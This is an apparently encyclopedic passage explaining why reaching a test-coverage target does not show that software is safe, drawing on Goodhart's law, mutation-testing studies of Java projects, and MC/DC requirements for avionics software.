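# Goodhart's law and test coverage: why satisfying a test-adequacy criterion does not show that a system is safe

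## What a test-adequacy criterion measures, and Goodhart's law

A test-adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when engineers have tested a system enough. It lists items for the tests to exercise, such as every line of a program, and coverage is the share of those items that the tests exercise. Programmers have measured coverage since the 1960s. Researchers later applied the idea to neural networks and automated driving. Neuron coverage is the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate, and scenario coverage is the share of a defined set of traffic situations that the tests include.

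Goodhart's law is the observation, from economics, that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or programs optimise the measure. Test coverage is likely to have this problem because it is easy to compute and raise, while the thing people want from their tests, that they find the system's faults, is hard to measure. A team can therefore reach full coverage and still know little about whether its system is safe.

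### Tests, faults and oracles

A test runs a system on a chosen input and usually compares the result with an expected one. A test suite is a set of tests that engineers run together on one system. A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results when something triggers the fault.

Faults in code often don't cause failures. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, gives the example of a function that should count the zeros in a list but starts at the second entry. It correctly returns 1 for the list 4, 6, 0, but returns 0 instead of 1 for 0, 4, 6. The fault is present in both runs, but it causes a failure only when the list begins with a zero.

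Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether a test's result is correct. It can be an assertion (a line in the test that reports a failure unless a stated condition holds), a specification, a crash detector or a person. Some oracles are much harder to provide than others. Detecting a crash is trivial, as *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) points out, whereas the easiest way to check that a file system works properly is to compare it with another that already does.

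The two most common criteria for ordinary software are statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the test suite executes, and branch coverage, the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the suite exercises. An "if" has two outcomes, true and false. When it has no "else" part, one test that makes the condition true can execute every statement but only one of the two branches.

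Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, write a test-adequacy criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test suite t. C returns a number between 0 and 1 when used as a measurement, and true or false when used as a stopping rule. Choosing a threshold turns any measurement into a stopping rule. They also note that testers must check a program's outputs against its specification, but that the adequacy score does not depend on the results.

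### Why testers need a stand-in

The natural way to grade a test suite would be by the share of existing faults it finds. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) points out that the number of undiscovered faults is unknowable, so developers and researchers use adequacy as a proxy. For Groce and colleagues, coverage is also practical because it still yields a number when every test passes. That is when testers most need one, because a clean run can mean either that the program is good or that the suite is weak.

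In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for criteria under which passing an adequate test suite would imply that the program had no errors. They set two requirements: all suites that satisfy the criterion must give the same verdict on a program, and for every error, at least one of those suites must reveal it. According to a survey by Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets both requirements and turned to workable approximations. The survey, published two decades after Goodenough and Gerhart's work, still described the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the correctness of the software that passes it as unclear. Studies of large Java programs have since measured the link between coverage and fault detection, with conflicting results.

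### Four steps from fault to detection

Part of the reason for the loose link is mechanical. A test has to get through four steps before it reveals a fault:

1. It must reach the faulty code, that is, execute it.
2. The faulty code must disturb the program's internal state, so that some variable holds a wrong value.
3. The disturbance must carry through to an output, or to some other state that the test can inspect.
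4. An oracle must examine that wrong part of the result and flag it.

In the zero-counting function, the list 4, 6, 0 meets two of these conditions. The test executes the faulty line, and the position counter starts at 1 instead of 0, but the final count is still correct. With the list 0, 4, 6, the function returns 0 instead of 1. A tester finds this error only if the test compares the result with 1.

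Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, measured how often tests fall short at each step. They planted 43,577 small changes in ten open-source Java projects, one at a time, and ran the projects' own tests against them, for a total of more than 1.1 million runs. For each run they compared the changed program's memory with the original's, once when the changed method finished and again at the end of the test, and recorded whether the test passed. They analysed only runs that had executed the changed code, so each one would have counted as covering it.

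Between 33% and 78% of the runs passed anyway, depending on the project. The highest pass rate was in jline-reader, where only 22% of runs failed although the disturbance was still present at the end of about 75% of them. The tests could have checked the wrong values, but no assertion did. Some passes are not missed defects, because some planted changes make no difference to what the program does and others alter a value that nobody relies on. Still, tests often execute altered code without flagging it, and statement coverage, branch coverage and most other coverage criteria record only that the code was executed.

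Mutation testing partly closes that gap. Each altered program in this experiment is a mutant, a copy of the original program with one small deliberate change. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite detects, excluding any that behave exactly like the original. A test must complete all four steps to detect a mutant, so a suite without working oracles scores badly.

The faults are artificial, though, so the mutation score is a second stand-in. Its defenders assume that competent programmers write nearly correct code, and that a suite able to detect simple changes will usually detect complicated combinations of them. In 2014 Groce and colleagues found the evidence for both assumptions interesting but not completely compelling. Mutants are also made only by altering existing code, while some of the worst faults consist of missing code.

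### A stopping distance that is 30 metres short

Suppose a vehicle's software needs to know how far the vehicle will travel before it comes to rest. A programmer writes a function for it, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, along with one test:

```python
def stopping_distance(v, a):
    return v**2 / (2 * a)

def test_stopping_distance():
    stopping_distance(20, 5)
```

The formula v²/(2a) gives only the braking distance. The vehicle also travels at full speed during the reaction time t, before the brakes engage, so the correct formula for stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a). At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², the function returns 400/10 = 40 m. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the vehicle travels another 30 m before braking, so the correct answer is 70 m.

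The test executes the function's only statement, and the function contains no decisions, so statement coverage and branch coverage are both 100%. The function returns the wrong number, but the test still passes because it contains no assertion.

Adding an assertion does not expose the error if the tester works out the expected value from the same formula, because the test will assert 40 and still pass. The test will also get a good mutation score. Replacing 2 * a with 2 + a makes the function return about 57, and replacing the squaring with doubling makes it return 4, so the assertion fails in both cases. The suite could detect every such mutant with the 30 metres still missing. The test fails on the original code only when the expected value comes from somewhere else, such as a requirement or a measurement on a track. The input matters too. At v = 0 both the correct and incorrect formulas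 give 0, so a test at standstill passes even with a perfect oracle. All of these tests have the same coverage, whether or not they detect the missing distance.

Marick (2000) named this family of defects in *Faults of Omission*. A coverage tool can list the lines that no test has run, but it cannot list the reaction-time term, because that term is not in the program. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example from error handling. A call can return one of three codes, for success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The program handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for success and one for the fatal error, reach 100% coverage. A third test, for the recoverable error, exposes the fault but does not raise coverage, so someone trimming the suite by coverage would consider it redundant and might well delete it.

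### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the stopping-distance example, nobody tried to raise the score. The test missed the fault because coverage is an incomplete measure, and it would be incomplete even without targets or bonuses. Goodhart's law is about the additional damage that results when people try to raise the score.

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for a measure of the money supply, usually the one whose past relationship with national income had been the most stable. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and those for the measures the banks had chosen had broken down the most. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost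 of Goodhart's own account, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

Neither sentence explains why the relationship should collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In each, someone cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so they select on a proxy M instead, for example by accepting only cases where M exceeds a threshold.

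The *regressional* variant can arise from noise alone. Let M = G + noise. Picking the cases with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for high noise, so their G is on average lower than their M. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, G is on average half of M. In testing, a team that compares fifty suites and keeps the one with the highest coverage has selected partly for luck.

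The *extremal* variant arises when selecting for high values of a measure leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal never applied. For instance, coverage may have tracked thoroughness among test suites that people wrote to check behaviour, but a tool that reaches 100% coverage with bizarre inputs produces a different kind of suite.

In the *causal* variant, the person who relies on the measure changes it in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, if a team leader removes untested files from the coverage report, the percentage rises but the suite finds the same number of faults.

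*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another person with their own goals. If a manager ties bonuses to 90% coverage, developers can earn them by writing tests without assertions.

An experiment by Groce and colleagues, run for another purpose, illustrates the causal variant of Goodhart's law. They had 192 randomly generated test suites for each of two versions of SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Mozilla's browser, with 30 minutes of computing time per suite. Branch coverage and the number of faults found were moderately correlated, at 0.31 and 0.36 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). But half the suites came from an improved generator that tended to raise both coverage and fault detection. When the researchers looked at each generator separately, the correlation nearly vanished in three of the four groups and was 0.29 in the fourth. Much of the overall correlation therefore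 came from the difference between generators. Higher coverage was a fair sign that a suite came from the better generator, so the researchers think coverage is useful for comparing testing methods. This does not show that raising coverage by some other means would find more faults.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not feel like something the original law was about. The second objection seems historically fair, but the regressional case still matters for testing because it affects teams in which nobody cheats. The software writer Hillel Wayne goes further in *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, arguing that even wholly honest pursuit of a metric does harm if people take it far enough. One of Wayne's examples is test coverage, which diverges from thoroughness when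 the same lines need checks for many different properties, or when the worst bugs appear only once components work together.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves, in a formal model, that whether over-optimising a measure is harmful or merely useless depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The tail describes how likely very large discrepancies are. When it is long, optimising the measure can leave the goal less well met.

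### Three uses of coverage

People use a coverage score to find what is untested, to decide when to stop testing, and as a target for generating tests. The pressure to raise the score depends on how they use it.

Finding gaps is the least demanding use of a coverage figure. If no test ran a line, no test checked what the line does, and this follows without any statistics. Ned Batchelder, in *Flaws in coverage measurement*, calls statement coverage a good measure of what isn't being tested. For example, Apple's iOS once had a duplicated "goto fail" line in the code that verifies a server's identity, which made the program jump past the signature check and report success. No test could have executed that check, so a coverage report would have shown it as never run. Groce and colleagues caution that a busy team might still have seen the gap, decided that the check was inconvenient to test at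 that point, and moved on.

They compare it with Heartbleed, the 2014 vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the other party claimed to have sent, without checking, so it could send back passwords and keys stored next to the real data in memory. Tests could repeatedly execute all the code involved without exposing the fault, so measuring coverage would not have revealed a gap. In their judgement, ordinary mutation tools would probably not have helped either.

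Using coverage to decide when to stop testing requires a stronger assumption, that few serious faults remain once the score reaches the threshold. Such a rule saves money by sparing testers what Zhu and colleagues describe as redundant and unnecessary tests, although these would include the recoverable-error test from Google's example. Teams also commonly stop when time or money runs out, or when each further dollar of testing finds fewer bugs, but these rules are hardly more scientific.

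The pressure is greatest when coverage becomes the target. Some automated tools generate test inputs by trial and selection, keeping an input if it raises branch coverage. People do something similar when a company or regulator demands a coverage percentage. Groce and colleagues advise writing good suites that also happen to reach the required level, and they warn against "testing to the test". An automated tool that only maximises coverage can't follow this advice. It can finish testing the stopping-distance function after a single call, and adding an assertion would not raise its branch coverage.

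## Code coverage and fault detection in large Java programs

Before 2014, most research on coverage and fault detection used small programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, surveyed twelve earlier studies, and in most of them the largest program had fewer than 6,000 lines. Most of the studies found that test suites with higher coverage detect more faults, but they differed on how strong the link was, and some did not account for the number of tests. A larger suite usually executes more code and detects more faults, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if a coverage score gave no information beyond the size of the suite.

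### 31,000 random test suites

Inozemtseva and Holmes chose five open-source Java programs whose developers had written hundreds or thousands of tests. They drew 1,000 random subsets of each program's full suite at each of the sizes 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests, as far as the number of available tests allowed. This gave them 31,000 suites.

For each suite, the researchers measured statement coverage, decision coverage (also called branch coverage) and modified condition coverage. The last is much stricter because it requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision that combines n true-or-false conditions, so an "if" with four conditions needs 16. They included it because it resembles MC/DC, which aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software.

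The researchers used mutants as the faults, with a mutation tool generating between 9,552 and 50,302 per program, and gave each suite two scores. The raw score is the share of all detectable mutants that the suite detects. The normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite executes. A test can't detect a mutant in code it never runs, so the raw score tends to rise with coverage even when the checking is no more thorough. Suppose suite A covers half of a program and detects 80% of the mutants in that half, while suite B covers 60% and detects 70% of the mutants in the code it covers. If the mutants are evenly spread, A has a raw score of 40% and B has 42%, although A checks the code it runs more thoroughly. The normalised score is therefore a stricter test of whether suites with high coverage also check code carefully.

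To measure the link, they used Kendall's tau (τ), which depends only on how the suites rank. Take every possible pair of suites. A pair is concordant if the suite with higher coverage also has the higher detection score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Four suites with coverage of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% that detect 10, 30, 20 and 40 mutants form six pairs. The suite with higher coverage detects more mutants in every pair except the middle two suites, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, −1 that they are exactly reversed, and 0 that coverage doesn't help to predict which suite is better. Even modest values can be useful. Groce and colleagues note that at τ = 0.30, the suite with higher coverage is about twice as likely to be the better one as the worse one.

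### The correlations before and after fixing suite size

The table gives the five programs and the correlation between statement coverage and each score when suites of all sizes are pooled.

| Program | Lines of Java | Tests in full suite | Statement coverage of full suite | τ, raw score | τ, normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (Microsoft document library) | 283,845 | 1,415 | 67% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
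| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 724,089 | 7,947 | 76% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 178,018 | 628 | 27% | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (chart library) | 125,659 | 1,764 | 54% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (date and time library) | 80,462 | 3,857 | 91% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These correlations are moderate to very high, except for HSQLDB's normalised score. HSQLDB's suites with higher coverage detected a smaller share of the mutants in the code they executed, because they included tests that run a lot of code but detect few of the mutants in it. But HSQLDB is unusual in that its full suite executes only 27% of the statements yet detects 99.6% of the mutants, so nearly all the mutants must have been in code that the tests reach.

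The researchers then compared only suites of the same size. The correlations always fell, but by very different amounts. For Joda Time they fell from between 0.80 and 0.85 to essentially zero, and the correlation for Closure's normalised score also fell to essentially zero. For Apache POI the raw correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the type of coverage. Even τ = 0.46 is useful, since the suite with higher coverage is then the better one in about 73 of 100 pairs. In general, coverage kept a moderate correlation with raw scores and a low one with normalised scores. Joda Time and Closure had the largest and most comprehensive full suites of the five programs, so Inozemtseva and Holmes wondered whether the correlation weakens as a suite improves.

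The suites ranked almost identically under all three types of coverage, with τ of 0.91 or 0.92 between any two types, so a team learns little more from measuring the strictest type than from measuring statement coverage. *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites* similarly reports that newer criteria stricter than branch coverage generally did no better than branch coverage on realistic, incomplete suites.

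Results from test suites with incomplete coverage may not apply to suites with complete coverage. The random suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a link between coverage and fault detection only at that level. Inozemtseva and Holmes answer that a relationship that first appears at 90% coverage is of no practical use to most developers. This answer is weaker for aircraft software, where full coverage is mandatory.

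"Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" concludes that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but that a fixed coverage figure is unlikely to work as a quality target. It tentatively suggests using the mutation score instead.

### Mutants that the full suite missed

The experiment has a weakness in how it handles mutants that no test detected. Some of these mutants behave exactly like the original program, and telling them apart from those the tests missed requires manual inspection, which is impractical for tens of thousands of mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore assumed that every mutant that survived a program's full suite was undetectable. This excluded 35% of the mutants for Apache POI, 21% for JFreeChart, 11% each for Closure and Joda Time, and 0.4% for HSQLDB.

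This shortcut is common in such studies, but it gives every full suite a perfect score by definition. The experiment therefore measured how much of the full suite's ability to detect faults a random subset keeps. The data exclude any fault that all the developers' tests miss, and those faults matter most for safety. The researchers hoped that the excluded mutants were a random sample of all the mutants, but they gave a reason to doubt it. If developers often test for off-by-one errors, for example, the full suites will detect more mutants of that kind, and the set left after the exclusions will contain too many of them.

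### One suite from each of several hundred projects

A second paper at the same 2014 conference, *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), reported a strong correlation between statement coverage and mutation score. It pointed out that working developers seldom choose between several suites for one program. They have one suite and want to know whether it needs more work. The researchers therefore compared different projects, using the suite that each project's developers had written. They started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which only 729 had any tests. Build errors, failing tests and timeouts reduced the number they could analyze to 232.

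Across those projects τ was 0.82, so in about 91 of 100 pairs the project with higher statement coverage also had the higher mutation score. A line that set the mutation score at 0.87 times the statement coverage had an R² (the share of variation a model explains) of 0.94, but the researchers had forced the line through zero, which usually raises R². Adding project size or program complexity did not improve the prediction. Statement coverage also predicted the mutation score better than branch coverage (τ of 0.77) or path coverage (0.67), which counts routes through the code.

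The two papers' results contradict each other less than their titles do. Gopinath and colleagues compared suites that reach almost none of a program with suites that reach nearly all of it, and their mutation score counted mutants in code that the tests never ran. Their 0.82 is close to the 0.81 to 0.95 that Inozemtseva and Holmes found for raw scores before holding suite size constant. The projects Gopinath and colleagues studied were also far smaller, with a median of 686 lines.

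Both teams used mutants, which probably makes coverage look more closely linked to fault detection than it is. Mutation tools spread their changes evenly through a program, usually with at least one per statement, so a suite that skips many statements is bound to miss many mutants. Groce and colleagues warn that real faults may be distributed quite differently, in which case the link between coverage and detecting them could be much weaker.

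Gopinath and colleagues also repeated the analysis with suites from Randoop, a tool that generates tests at random and extends the ones that run properly. R² fell to 0.72 and τ to 0.54, so statement coverage was less closely linked to mutation score in the generated suites.

### Does fixing the suite size hide a real link?

In 2018 Mike Papadakis and colleagues applied the fixed-size design to the mutation score, testing how well it correlated with the detection of real faults instead of mutants. According to Chen and colleagues, the study used 231 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, and drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes for each fault. The mutation score correlated moderately to strongly with fault detection when suite size varied, but weakly or not at all when size was fixed. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that suite size explained the correlation.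 If they were right, the mutation score, which Inozemtseva and Holmes had suggested as a replacement for coverage, had the same weakness as coverage.

Chen and colleagues disputed this in 2020, arguing that fixing the suite size can mechanically suppress a correlation even when a strong relationship exists. Their group included Holmes and Gopinath, whose 2014 studies had reached opposite results.

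One of their examples is a fault in the Closure compiler, labelled Closure-100. The pool of available tests has N = 6,068 tests, and K = 23 of them detect the fault. If a researcher draws n tests at random, the probability that at least one of them detects it is

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that all n tests come from the 6,045 that miss the fault. A 10% sample has 607 tests. Each of the 23 detecting tests then has about a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance of leaving out all of them is roughly 0.9²³, or 0.09. The probability of detecting the fault is therefore 0.91.

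About nine suites in ten detect the fault, then, and detection hardly varies from suite to suite. That limits how strongly anything can correlate with it. Papadakis and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. Detection of a single fault is either yes or no, while mutation scores take many values, so the points can't all lie on one line. If the mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

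r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability 1 − p. The ceiling is highest, at about 0.80, when half of the suites detect the fault. At p = 0.91 it is about 0.56. By the usual rules of thumb, even a perfect relationship would then look moderate.

The next table applies both formulas to four sample sizes and sets the results beside the correlations that Chen and colleagues observed.

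| Sample, as share of the test pool | Probability of detecting Closure-100 | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters, but at every size it is a little over half of the ceiling. This nearly constant ratio suggests that most of the decline comes from the ceiling, although Chen and colleagues advise against correcting for it by dividing the correlation by the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the exact distribution of the mutation scores. Closure-100 isn't an extreme case, since at a sample size of 10% the ceiling is below 0.1 for 15% of the 231 faults.

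Another fault, Lang-51, is harder to reconcile with the idea that suite size produces the correlation between mutation score and fault detection. If it did, fixing the size should have weakened the correlation for every fault. For Lang-51, which only one test in its pool detects, the correlation rose from 0.39 when suite size varied between 0 and 20% of the pool to between 0.57 and 0.70 when the size was fixed.

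### How far the reply reaches

Inozemtseva and Holmes used Kendall's tau to correlate coverage with the share of thousands of mutants that a suite detects, which is not a yes-or-no outcome. The ceiling of 0.56 therefore does not apply to their results and cannot explain Joda Time's fall to zero.

Two other objections from Chen and colleagues do apply. First, coverage and suite size are so closely related that holding one constant removes much of the variation in the other. If size completely determined coverage, all suites of one size would have the same coverage, and the correlation would be undefined. Second, random subsets are a poor model of how people test. A developer writes tests to check a new feature or reproduce a bug, and the number of tests follows from that. A developer can also merge ten tests into one without changing what they check.

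The underlying disagreement is about why test suites with higher coverage detect more faults. Larger suites may both cover more code and detect more faults, with coverage itself contributing nothing. Or a developer who wants higher coverage may write more tests, which then find more faults. In that case, coverage improves fault detection through the extra tests, and holding their number fixed removes the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Or a careful developer may produce a large suite with high coverage and good fault detection. Correlations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

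Groce and colleagues had already distinguished two hypotheses in 2014. The "strong coverage hypothesis" is that coverage correlates at least moderately with fault detection across realistic suites, and that no trivial factor such as suite size explains the correlation. The "weak coverage hypothesis" is limited to suites that come from different people or different methods, and it allows for a common cause, such as a better testing process. Random subsets of one suite differ only by chance, so they can't test the weak hypothesis. Few people would need to choose between such subsets.

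For Joda Time, among equally large random samples of one team's tests, coverage did not indicate which samples detected more faults. This result is narrow, because two teams that test the same program in different ways could still differ in both coverage and fault detection.

### Choosing tests by coverage

Chen and colleagues proposed a different way to account for suite size and tried it on the same 231 real faults. They went through the developers' tests in random order, keeping a test only if it increased coverage, until no remaining test could. They did the same with mutants, keeping a test only if it detected a mutant that the tests already kept had missed. After each addition, they checked whether the suite detected the real fault and compared the result with that of a random suite of equal size. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each fault.

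Choosing tests by coverage worked better than choosing them at random. Until everything coverable had been covered, it was also on average at least as good as choosing by mutants, which takes far more computing. Mutants became useful after that point because many were still undetected. Choosing by coverage first and then by mutants worked best at every suite size. Google has a similar arrangement for its own code, which it adopted for practical reasons.

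This is the best evidence here that coverage matters beyond the number of tests. It also shows that stopping when coverage is complete can leave faults undetected. When the researchers cut full suites down to the tests needed for coverage, the suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect the fault, whereas most suites cut down using mutants kept it.

The experiment included only faults that at least one existing test could detect, so it cannot show how coverage relates to faults that all of those tests miss. It also selected from tests that developers had already written, complete with assertions. Coverage was a good guide for choosing among those tests, but nobody in the experiment wrote tests to raise coverage.

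### Bugs that users reported after release

The faults that matter for safety are those still in the program when people start using it. In *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017) looked for a link between coverage and bugs reported after release. For 100 open-source Java projects of 5,000 to about 238,000 lines, they ran each project's own tests on a version that had been out for at least six months and counted the confirmed bugs in its public bug tracker. Coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93% and averaged 38%.

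They found essentially no relationship between coverage and bugs. The correlation between coverage and the number of bugs was τ = −0.043, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.531). For bugs per line of code, τ was 0.105, which was also not significant and was positive, though we would expect a negative correlation if coverage prevented bugs. For individual files, the correlation between coverage and bugs per line was −0.021. This is statistically significant because there were tens of thousands of files, but it is far too small to be useful.

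The researchers did find a moderate negative correlation (τ = −0.253) between a project's coverage divided by its complexity and its number of bugs. But complexity grows with the size of a program, and larger programs have more bugs, so this correlation may only reflect project size. It disappeared when the researchers also counted bugs per line.

Because these bugs are real, the study is a useful check on the work with mutants, but bug reports are a noisy measure. A popular program gets more reports than an obscure one with the same number of faults. Developers may also test their most fault-prone code hardest, which would hide a benefit of testing. Kochhar and colleagues did not measure how much people used each program, so they can't rule out that higher coverage prevented some bugs. Still, knowing a project's coverage is almost no help in predicting how many bugs its users will report.

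### Low coverage and high coverage

Low coverage is still a good warning sign despite these findings, because tests cannot check code they never run. Much of the strong correlation across projects probably comes from the low-coverage end, where some suites barely run the program.

High coverage is much weaker evidence, partly because tests can keep finding new faults after coverage levels off. Wei, Meyer and Oriol, whose experiment Gopinath and colleagues summarise, ran random tests on 14 classes written in Eiffel. Branch coverage rose quickly at first and correlated well with the number of faults found. Later it levelled off while the tests went on finding new faults, and the correlation became very weak. By then the testers could no longer use coverage to judge whether continuing was worthwhile.

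*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) examines JavaScript projects that use snapshot tests, which record a program's output once and fail if it later changes. Median statement coverage in 249 of these projects was 86.7%. The researchers could run mutation testing on only 51 of them, where the median mutation score was 36.5%. The two medians come from different sets of projects, so the gap between them is only a rough indication. The median score was 68.4% when counting only mutants in code that the tests executed, which is a fairer measure. The typical suite therefore missed about a third of the mutants in code that it ran, although some of them may not have changed the program's behaviour.

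None of these studies is a direct test of Goodhart's law. The researchers drew random subsets, selected from existing tests or used each project's suite as they found it. Some of the projects may have had coverage targets, but nobody compared suites written to raise the score with suites written for other reasons. Inozemtseva and Holmes's warning against coverage targets therefore goes beyond their data, and they acknowledge that correlations cannot establish causes. A target could work better than their results suggest if it leads a team to write proper tests for neglected code, or worse if the team meets it with tests that execute the code and check nothing.

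## Tests generated to satisfy coverage: avionics software and fuzzing

The Java studies mostly measured coverage on tests that people had written to check something. The effect of a coverage target is easier to see when a program generates tests solely to increase coverage. Researchers have tried this on aircraft software, where high coverage can be compulsory, and the generated tests often detected fewer faults than random inputs did. Fuzzers, which feed altered inputs to other software to make it crash, are also designed to increase coverage, yet they have found many real bugs.

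### MC/DC and the standard DO-178C

A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" in it, such as "the autopilot is on". A decision is a complete true-or-false expression, which may combine several conditions. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires every condition and every decision to come out both true and false during testing, and each condition to change the outcome of its decision by itself. For the decision "A and B", three tests satisfy MC/DC: one with both true, one with only A false, and one with only B false. A test with both false doesn't help satisfy it, because changing either condition alone would leave the outcome false.

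A decision with n conditions usually needs about n + 1 tests, so ten conditions take about 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as a basis for approving the software in civil aircraft. Like its predecessor, DO-178B, it requires MC/DC for the most critical class of software, whose failure could bring an aircraft down. Engineers who follow the standard derive their tests from the software's requirements, then measure coverage to see which code those tests missed. A gap may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code serves no requirement.

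Gay, Staats and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015) that keeping to this order depends on the testers' honesty, and that some will inevitably use automated tools to generate whatever tests they need to reach the required coverage. The coverage figure itself can also be wrong. A team working for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tried a prototype test suite on three coverage measurement tools and found anomalies in all three.

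### One decision or two

MC/DC has a weakness even when no automated tool generates the tests. Suppose a program should compute (A and B) or C. Three letters give the values of A, B and C in each test, so TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

If the program computes this as one decision, MC/DC needs at least four tests. To show that A matters, the tester must change A while keeping B true and C false, which takes TTF and FTF. Showing that B matters takes TTF again and TFF. To show that C matters, the tester must change C while "A and B" is false. FTF already covers the case where C is false, so one more test with C true, such as TFT, completes the suite.

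A programmer could write the same logic on two lines:

```
x = A and B
out = x or C
```

Under MC/DC, each line now counts as a separate decision, and the tests TTF, FTF and TFT satisfy the criterion. They cover the three combinations of A and B required for the first line and the three combinations of x and C required for the second.

Now suppose the programmer forgets B and writes x = A. The table compares the correct and faulty versions.

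| Test | Correct x | Correct output | Faulty x | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | true | true |
| FTF | false | false | false | false |
| TFT | false | true | true | true |
| TFF | false | false | true | true |

The first three tests all give the correct output, so they miss the fault. TFT makes x wrong, but because C is true, "x or C" is true whatever the value of x. This is called masking, where one value prevents another from affecting the result. In terms of the four steps from fault to detection, TFT reaches the fault and makes the program's state wrong, but the error does not carry through to the output. TFF, which only the single-decision version requires, exposes the fault.

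The comparison assumes that the tester chose the tests using the correct program. If the tester had used the faulty one, B would be missing from the code, and neither version would require TFF. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2008) gives an example that avoids this difficulty. Its faulty code computes (A or B) and C where it should compute (A and B) and C. When the code is split over two lines, a suite can satisfy MC/DC with C false in the two tests where A and B differ. The output is then false whether the code uses "or" or "and", so the suite misses the fault. When the code is on a single line, MC/DC requires C to be true in those tests, which exposes the fault.

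Rajan and colleagues measured the effect on six civil aviation systems. They made two versions of each system with the same behaviour, one with its logic split into many small decisions and one with those decisions merged. They generated test suites that reached the highest achievable MC/DC on the split version, then measured the MC/DC of the same suites on the merged version. It fell by 29.5% on average, and in the worst case from 100% to 13.6%. Two toy examples showed almost no change, so researchers who tried only small programs could have missed the problem.

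Programmers often split decisions for good reasons, such as making code easier to read or not computing the same value twice. But splitting also makes MC/DC easier to satisfy, and a team under pressure could split decisions for that reason alone. That would be causal Goodhart, because the score would rise without the tests getting better at finding faults. Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues (2008), in *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure*, recommend measuring MC/DC on the merged version, which would make it much harder to raise the score this way.

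### A test generator that bypassed the logic

Engineers can generate tests for coverage with a model checker, a tool that searches a system's reachable states for one that violates a given rule. They give it a rule they expect to be false, such as "this decision never comes out true". If the model checker finds a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule, that sequence becomes a test. Repeating this for every item the coverage criterion requires produces a suite with the highest achievable coverage.

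In 2004, Heimdahl, George and Weber compared random tests with tests generated to satisfy coverage criteria (*Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*). They used a model of a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's actual position, speed and altitude with the desired ones and computes corrections. They planted 100 faults, one at a time, in the part that decides which flight modes are active. Then they generated suites for three coverage criteria and gave a random test generator the same amount of computing time. The random tests revealed 66 of the faults, while the suites generated for coverage revealed 32, 58 and 56.

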